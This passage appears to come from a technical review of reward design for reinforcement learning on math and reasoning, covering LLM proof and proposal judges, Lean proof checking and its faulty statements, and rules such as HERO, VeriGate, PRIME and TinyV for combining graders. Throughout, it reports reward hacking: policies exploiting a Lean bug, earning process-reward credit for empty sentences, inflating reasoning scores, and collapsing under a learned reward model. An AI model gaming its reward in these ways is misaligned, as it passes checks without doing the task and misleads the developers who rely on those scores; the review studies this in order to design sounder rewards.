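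None of these judges had special training in grading proofs, and each read a proof only once per rubric, so the results don't contradict DeepSeek's. But they suggest that developers can't get a reliable grader of advanced proofs just by prompting a model that is good at writing them.

#### Choosing between research proposals

Research ideas are harder to judge than flawed proofs, which contain an error to find. Two ideas for a project may both have merit, and researchers may not learn for years which was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments.

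The researchers themselves often disagreed. When they first scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, their estimated agreement was only 53%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and sometimes found that one of them had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised scores they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

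The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, its score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so it may not have done better than guessing. Nearly all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at other tasks.

The models may have judged the wrong quality. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, even though a proposal that fits its question can still be a poor use of a year's work.

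The test is too small to rank the models reliably, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers. But the results show no sign that models automatically get better at judging research ideas as they get better at solving problems.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a related weakness in older judges. When ranking proposals for the same research question, the judges agreed with a human panel less than individual human reviewers did, even when the judges' scores were close to the panel's average. For example, if people score three proposals 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 and a judge scores them 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, the judge is off by only 0.13 on average but ranks the worst proposal first. GRPO, which compares the responses in a group, would then reward the wrong one.

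### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a judge's opinion of a proof by writing it in a formal language, where every definition and step has an exact meaning. Lean is the formal language most widely used with language models. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, then accepts or rejects the proof. Lean can therefore serve as an outcome verifier for proofs.

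The kernel checks every step of a proof in the same way, without an answer key or any understanding of the idea behind the proof. A stronger policy therefore can't get a mistake past it with confident writing or a long argument. A flawed positive like solution B, which cancelled the sixes in 16/64, can't pass because the policy would have to justify the cancellation, and no valid rule permits it.

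But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not say what the mathematician meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns 0 if the result would be negative. It can therefore prove that

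$$(n-(n+1))+1 = 1$$

for every natural number $n$, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is 0. Lean also defines division by zero to give 0. Neither convention makes Lean inconsistent, but someone who forgets them can write a theorem with an unintended meaning.

One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean translation required only the inequality. Another translation contained contradictory assumptions. It described $N$ as the shortest period of a sequence by stating that no smaller number was a period, but its definition of a period always counted 0 as one. No sequence could satisfy the assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof passed without dealing with the problem.

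Automatic checks of about 10,000 problem statements produced 4,833 warnings, of which Lean could confirm 398. These numbers are not an error rate, because the collections included several versions of the same problems and many warnings were harmless. Half of the confirmed faults were statements that one collection had introduced as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

#### How bad statements affect training

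A faulty statement can make a problem either too hard or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two proving models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. The models' success rates fell on a collection in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

Statements that are too easy probably harm a policy in training more than statements that are impossible to prove. Every attempt at an impossible statement earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from it under GRPO and the developer wastes some computing power. But when a statement is too easy, the policy earns a full reward for proving something other than the intended theorem. If enough statements share the same flaw, such as contradictory assumptions, the policy could learn to look for it.

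This has already produced a misleading success on a research problem. Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, solved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof. The proof was valid and exposed the mistake in the statement, but it didn't settle the original problem.

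The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. If the same software had supplied this model's training reward, each use of the bug would have reinforced the behavior, though three cases don't show that the model had learned to seek it out.

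Developers have since fixed the bug, and Lean's community has released a stricter checker that accepts only a short list of axioms. Such repairs can close a loophole permanently, but no equivalent repair exists for a language model that accepts a flawed argument.

#### Checking the statement

Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what it should. This is much easier than checking the proof, because a statement may take a few lines where its proof takes hundreds of pages. One check also covers every attempt a policy makes at the same problem. But the person checking has to know the mathematics and Lean's conventions, and follow the definitions the statement uses.

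Language models can help with this, but not yet reliably. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches it was asked to look for, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real fault. It was much better at spotting missing conditions or mismatched definitions than at spotting mistranslations, which requires understanding what the original problem meant. Formal proof therefore still needs a judge, but the judge has much less to check.

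### More proofs than people can read

Models can already write proofs faster than people can check them. Even on coursework problems, specialists working with Gonzalez and colleagues took about 45 minutes to check each proof. The models had a limit of just over half an hour per attempt, and developers can run many copies of a model at once.

New research would take much longer to check. Suppose a model wrote 500 mathematics papers and a specialist needed a working week to check each one. Checking them all would take one person about ten years, and few specialists could cover all the subjects. Finding only a few mistakes in the first days would be weak evidence of a low error rate, because most of the papers would still be unread.

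Papers that came with Lean proofs would take much less human work to check. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the result described in the paper. Lean would reject a proof in which a step depended on a wrong sign, but if the wrong sign were in the statement itself, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a reader would have to notice the error.

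## Which signal should decide when they conflict

Few training questions come with a formal proof, so developers often pair an imperfect answer checker with an imperfect grader of reasoning and need a rule for when the two disagree. On the toy question, the string-matcher accepts B, which cancelled the sixes in 16/64, and rejects C, which gave the right answer as 0.25. A good grader of reasoning would reject B and accept C.

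The table shows the advantages that GRPO would give the four solutions under several rules, if the second grader made no mistakes. The last row assumes that a cheap grader scores A and D with high confidence but B and C with low confidence.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward model ranks solutions that got the same verdict | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
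| Step grader used only when every attempt fails | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Both graders must accept | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Answer counts for 20%, steps for 80% | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| Judge rechecks rejected answers | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Expensive check settles doubtful cases | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

In practice, a grader used alongside the answer checker makes mistakes, so a developer also has to consider how much reward a policy could earn by exploiting them. The experiments mostly support letting a reliable answer checker overrule a learned score. They provide less evidence about questions where the checker gives every attempt the same verdict.

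### Ranking solutions within a verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined an answer-checking program with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. They had compared graders on 750 responses to questions whose answers are hard to mark. At one cut-off, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. The best answer-checking program accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

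Their method, HERO, therefore gives the program priority. It first separates the solutions to a question by the program's verdict. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $z$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the program rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta z & \text{if the program accepts it.}\end{cases}$$

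For questions with easy-to-check answers, HERO sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05. Rejected answers then earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no reward-model score can lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. B still scores far higher than C, because HERO keeps the program's mistakes and only adds distinctions among solutions with the same verdict.

The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 questions of each kind. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

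| Training questions | Test questions | Reward model alone, % | Program alone, % | HERO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

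HERO did best in every comparison, but its lead was much smaller when the training questions were hard to check. Those questions may also have been harder to solve, since the researchers chose ones where the program had rejected a generated answer, and some of those answers were probably actually wrong.

Adding the two scores worked less well. On the easy-to-check tests, the best of three weightings reached 58.7%, about the same as the program alone. In a weighted sum, a wrong answer can outrank a right one if the reward model scores it high enough.

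HERO's bands offer little protection when every solution to a question gets the same verdict. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies even small differences, so the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from that question.

Much of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking rejected answers, some of which are correct. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 hard-to-mark questions, ranking only the rejected answers raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%. Ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2%, and doing both raised it to 73.2%.

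Tao and colleagues also give more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and report that this added 3.8 points on hard-to-check questions. But every solution to a question gets the same weight, so the weight cancels out if training divides by the standard deviation. The gain is therefore meaningful only if training skipped that division. Skipping it would also have kept the bands narrow.

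The experiments only partly test whether a policy can exploit HERO. When a policy was trained on hard-to-check questions with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. HERO's accuracy held steady over 300 steps, but that run used easy-to-check questions, and training on those with the reward model alone hadn't caused a collapse either.

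HERO's main extra computation is running a reward model on every solution. A larger reward model may not justify the added computation, since a 72-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 0.8 points on easy-to-check questions but lowered it by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math.

### Step scores when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* restricts the learned grader further. It uses a PRM only when the checker rejects every attempt at a question and GRPO would otherwise have no training signal. If the checker accepts some attempts and rejects others, training uses ordinary GRPO.

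For example, suppose the policy had written only C and D, both of which the string-matcher rejects. *VeriGate* adds each step's score to the scores of the steps after it, then normalises these sums. If every step is scored correctly, the sums are 2 and 1 for C's two steps and 1 and 0 for D's. The advantages are +1.41 and 0 for C, and 0 and −1.41 for D. Training therefore discourages D's mistaken division without penalising the correct step before it. *DeepSeekMath*'s method, which normalises the scores before summing them, would have given that correct step an advantage of −1.15.

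The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH. The PRM was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter grader.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K, % | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, GRPO | 71.11 | 39.80 |
| Answer checker, Dr. GRPO | 71.80 | 44.40 |
| Product of step scores | 31.16 | 14.20 |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 71.00 | 39.60 |
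| Separate step scores on every question | 67.70 | 34.00 |
| *VeriGate* | 72.10 | 41.60 |

Using the product of the step scores as the reward on every question more than halved accuracy on GSM8K, compared with using the answer checker's verdict. Using it only on questions where the checker accepted no attempt removed almost all of that loss. This is good evidence that the checker should decide whenever it accepts some attempts and rejects others.

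This danger doesn't arise in every case. A 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same on GSM8K with the product as its reward (92.00%) as with the answer checker (92.33%). This stronger model could already solve most of the questions, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much training could change its behavior.

The case for using step scores at all is weaker. *VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but that figure is the average of the relative gains on six tests. The average score rose only three points, from 24.8% to 27.8%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step grader, scored higher on MATH-500.

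The PRM also has more influence than the word "fallback" suggests, because before training the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH questions. These are the harder questions, and the same PRM's scores matched correctness less well on harder problem sets.

To test for exploitation, the researchers trained policies on questions where every attempt had failed after a first round of training. A policy rewarded with the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the step grader used to train it but only 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s grader. *VeriGate*'s policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively, so it seems to have relied less on one grader's quirks. But both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

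*VeriGate* also proves that its advantages don't change if every sum for a question rises by the same amount. The proof doesn't rule out padding, because extra steps with positive scores still raise the sums for the steps before them.

*ReCode* (2025) takes the opposite approach in programming. It counts a learned score for the reasoning only if the code passes its tests. Persuasive reasoning therefore can't raise a failing program's reward, but the policy still learns nothing when every program fails. *ReCode* uses this rule because policies had inflated their reasoning scores without writing better code when training added the two rewards together.

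### Requiring a right answer and sound reasoning

Neither HERO nor *VeriGate* stops training from encouraging B. To do that, a grader of reasoning has to be able to veto an accepted answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested such a rule. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the implicit-reward method of the same name.) The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer is right}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reasoning is sound}].$$

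DeepSeek used a similar product when it multiplied its proof judge's reward by a meta-verifier's score.

Wang and colleagues used language models to judge both the answer and the reasoning, so C could also pass if the judge matched 0.25 to 1/4. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests after 300 training steps.

| Grader | What had to be right | 8B policy, % | 14B policy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
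| Math-Verify program | Answer | 35.04 | 39.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer | 37.12 | 43.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer and reasoning | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and reasoning | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Answer and reasoning | 41.26 | 44.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer and reasoning | 41.70 | 47.07 |

The two gpt-oss-120b rows are the cleanest comparison because only the reward rule differs between them. Checking the reasoning as well raised the smaller policy's average by 4.6 points and the larger one's by 3.9. However, the larger policy's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.7% on AIME 2025 but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions.

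A weak judge can cancel the benefit of checking the reasoning as well as the answer. When Qwen3-4B checked both, the smaller policy did slightly worse than when a program checked only answers. Requiring both to pass removes the reward for correct answers with flawed reasoning, but it also denies a sound solution any reward if the judge wrongly rejects its reasoning.

Even gpt-oss-120b correctly judged only 45.9% of the benchmark's solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. That figure is a poor guide to its usual error rate because the researchers kept only solutions on which the model's verdicts varied over eight readings, which excluded both the flaws it always caught and those it never caught.

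Most final-answer scores on the tests rose, which is some evidence that the policies didn't merely learn to get high scores from the judge. Ding and colleagues' penalty on flawed positives also eventually led to higher accuracy. But the *PRIME* experiments didn't test whether the trained policies' reasoning had become sounder or just harder to fault.

The rule takes a lot of compute because a large model has to read whole solutions. Developers can reduce this by checking the answers first and having the model read only the solutions with correct answers, since the others score 0 whatever their reasoning.

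#### How much weight the steps should get

A veto on the whole solution treats one bad step like ten. A softer rule gives partial credit:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}},$$

where $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of correct steps. If $\alpha$ is above one half, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Below that, good steps can outweigh the answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$, D earns 0.4 for getting one of its two steps right, while B earns 0.2 for its answer alone.

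Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested several mixtures of answer and step rewards on artificial arithmetic problems. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems needing 11 to 14 operations, then tested it on problems needing 15 to 20. Including the steps in the reward improved single-attempt performance by 4–5%. A mixture of 20% answer reward and 80% step reward gave the best balance. Rewarding an answer only if every step was correct also brought substantial improvements.

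These results probably depend on the step grader being almost perfect. Each problem came with a complete map of the quantities needed to solve it, and a program compared the policy's steps with that map and counted any missing step as wrong. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues' policy got full marks from a PRM for a sentence with no mathematics. If that PRM's score had the same 80% weight in the reward, the sentence would earn 0.8 on every question. The tests behind these results also counted a solution as correct only if its steps were correct, so they partly measured what the reward had trained.

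Mixing in a learned grader's scores has worked less well. *VeriGate* reports that when the answer reward was added to PRM scores on every question, raising the answer reward's weight brought no consistent improvement. HERO also outperformed every weighted sum it was tested against.

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a reward for part of the reasoning also has to be applied to the right part of the text. Their policy decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown by arguing for each possibility in a separate passage. Lean checks the proofs in the passages arguing for true and false. Each passage receives its own reward, partly for a valid proof, and the whole response receives another for the final answer.

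Rewarding only the response as a whole gave an average accuracy of 92.70% on six sets of logic questions. Adding each passage's reward to that passage alone raised accuracy to 93.67%, while spreading it over the whole response lowered accuracy to 90.76%. The gain is small, and random rewards alone raised accuracy from 90.00% before training to 91.94%. The loss is twice as large as the gain, so it is harder to dismiss.

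### A second opinion on rejected answers

Wrongly rejected answers like C need a different fix. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that a rule-based program rejects. A solution earns the reward if either grader accepts it. C then earns the reward, but B still gets one it doesn't deserve, and there is a new risk that TinyV will accept D.

The remedy is most useful early in training. At that stage, the program found no right answer to 50% of the questions, while language models that reviewed the same responses found none for 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the policy had given a right answer that earned no reward. The program's mistakes also spread as the policy tried new ways to write its answers. By the end, the program had wrongly rejected at least one answer to about half of the questions.

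Xu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question. If the program rejects all eight and TinyV accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. This strongly reinforces the response, which is useful if its answer is right. But if TinyV accepted a wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake just as strongly, on a question that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

TinyV takes little compute because it is small and reads only rejected answers. Policies trained with it achieved pass rates up to 10% higher, so they probably didn't find a serious loophole in it. But ordinary training tests a judge less thoroughly than a deliberate search for loopholes, and Huang and colleagues found that some judges accept responses containing only a brace.

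Developers could use both TinyV and a check on reasoning, because they correct different mistakes. TinyV would restore C's reward, and the reasoning check would remove B's. However, the policy would then have two learned graders to exploit.

### Paying for a stronger check

A developer who has a trustworthy but expensive grader, such as a human expert, can save it for doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out which cases those are. Suppose a cheap grader's score $W$ is the true probability that an answer is right, and a mistake in either direction costs as much as four expensive checks. The best choice then costs

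$$\min\{1,\; 4(1-W),\; 4W\},$$

where the three terms are the costs of checking, accepting and rejecting. The developer should accept answers that score above 0.75, reject those below 0.25 and pay for a check on the rest.

This works only if the grader's scores are accurate as probabilities and often close to 0 or 1. A grader that scored every answer with the overall success rate would be accurate on average but would not help tell one answer from another.

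Nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust them as results arrive. They also send a random sample of the confident verdicts for the stronger check. Without these audits, a developer would not discover that the weaker grader was confidently accepting solutions like B.

One test used a fixed language model that solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. Checking every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with an average of 5.32 compute-intensive checks per puzzle. The selective rule solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while the lightweight grader alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the lightweight grader's scores were less decisive. The rule reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

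The method also comes with a guarantee that the share of wrong answers it accepts will stay close to a chosen target. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the questions or the quality of the cheap grader, but it needs a lot of data. Over a long run, the main term in its margin of error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}},$$

where $N$ is the number of wrong answers, $q$ is the smallest audit rate and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 10% audits and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. Large training runs produce enough answers for that, but people couldn't audit so many.

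Kiyani and colleagues didn't use the rule to train a policy. If a policy learned to write wrong answers that scored highly on the weaker check, the audits would gradually raise the threshold for acceptance. More answers would go to the stronger check, so the rule would save less work. The policy could also learn bad behavior before the threshold had risen enough to prevent it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, preventing the worst collapse required an accurate checker on every second training step.
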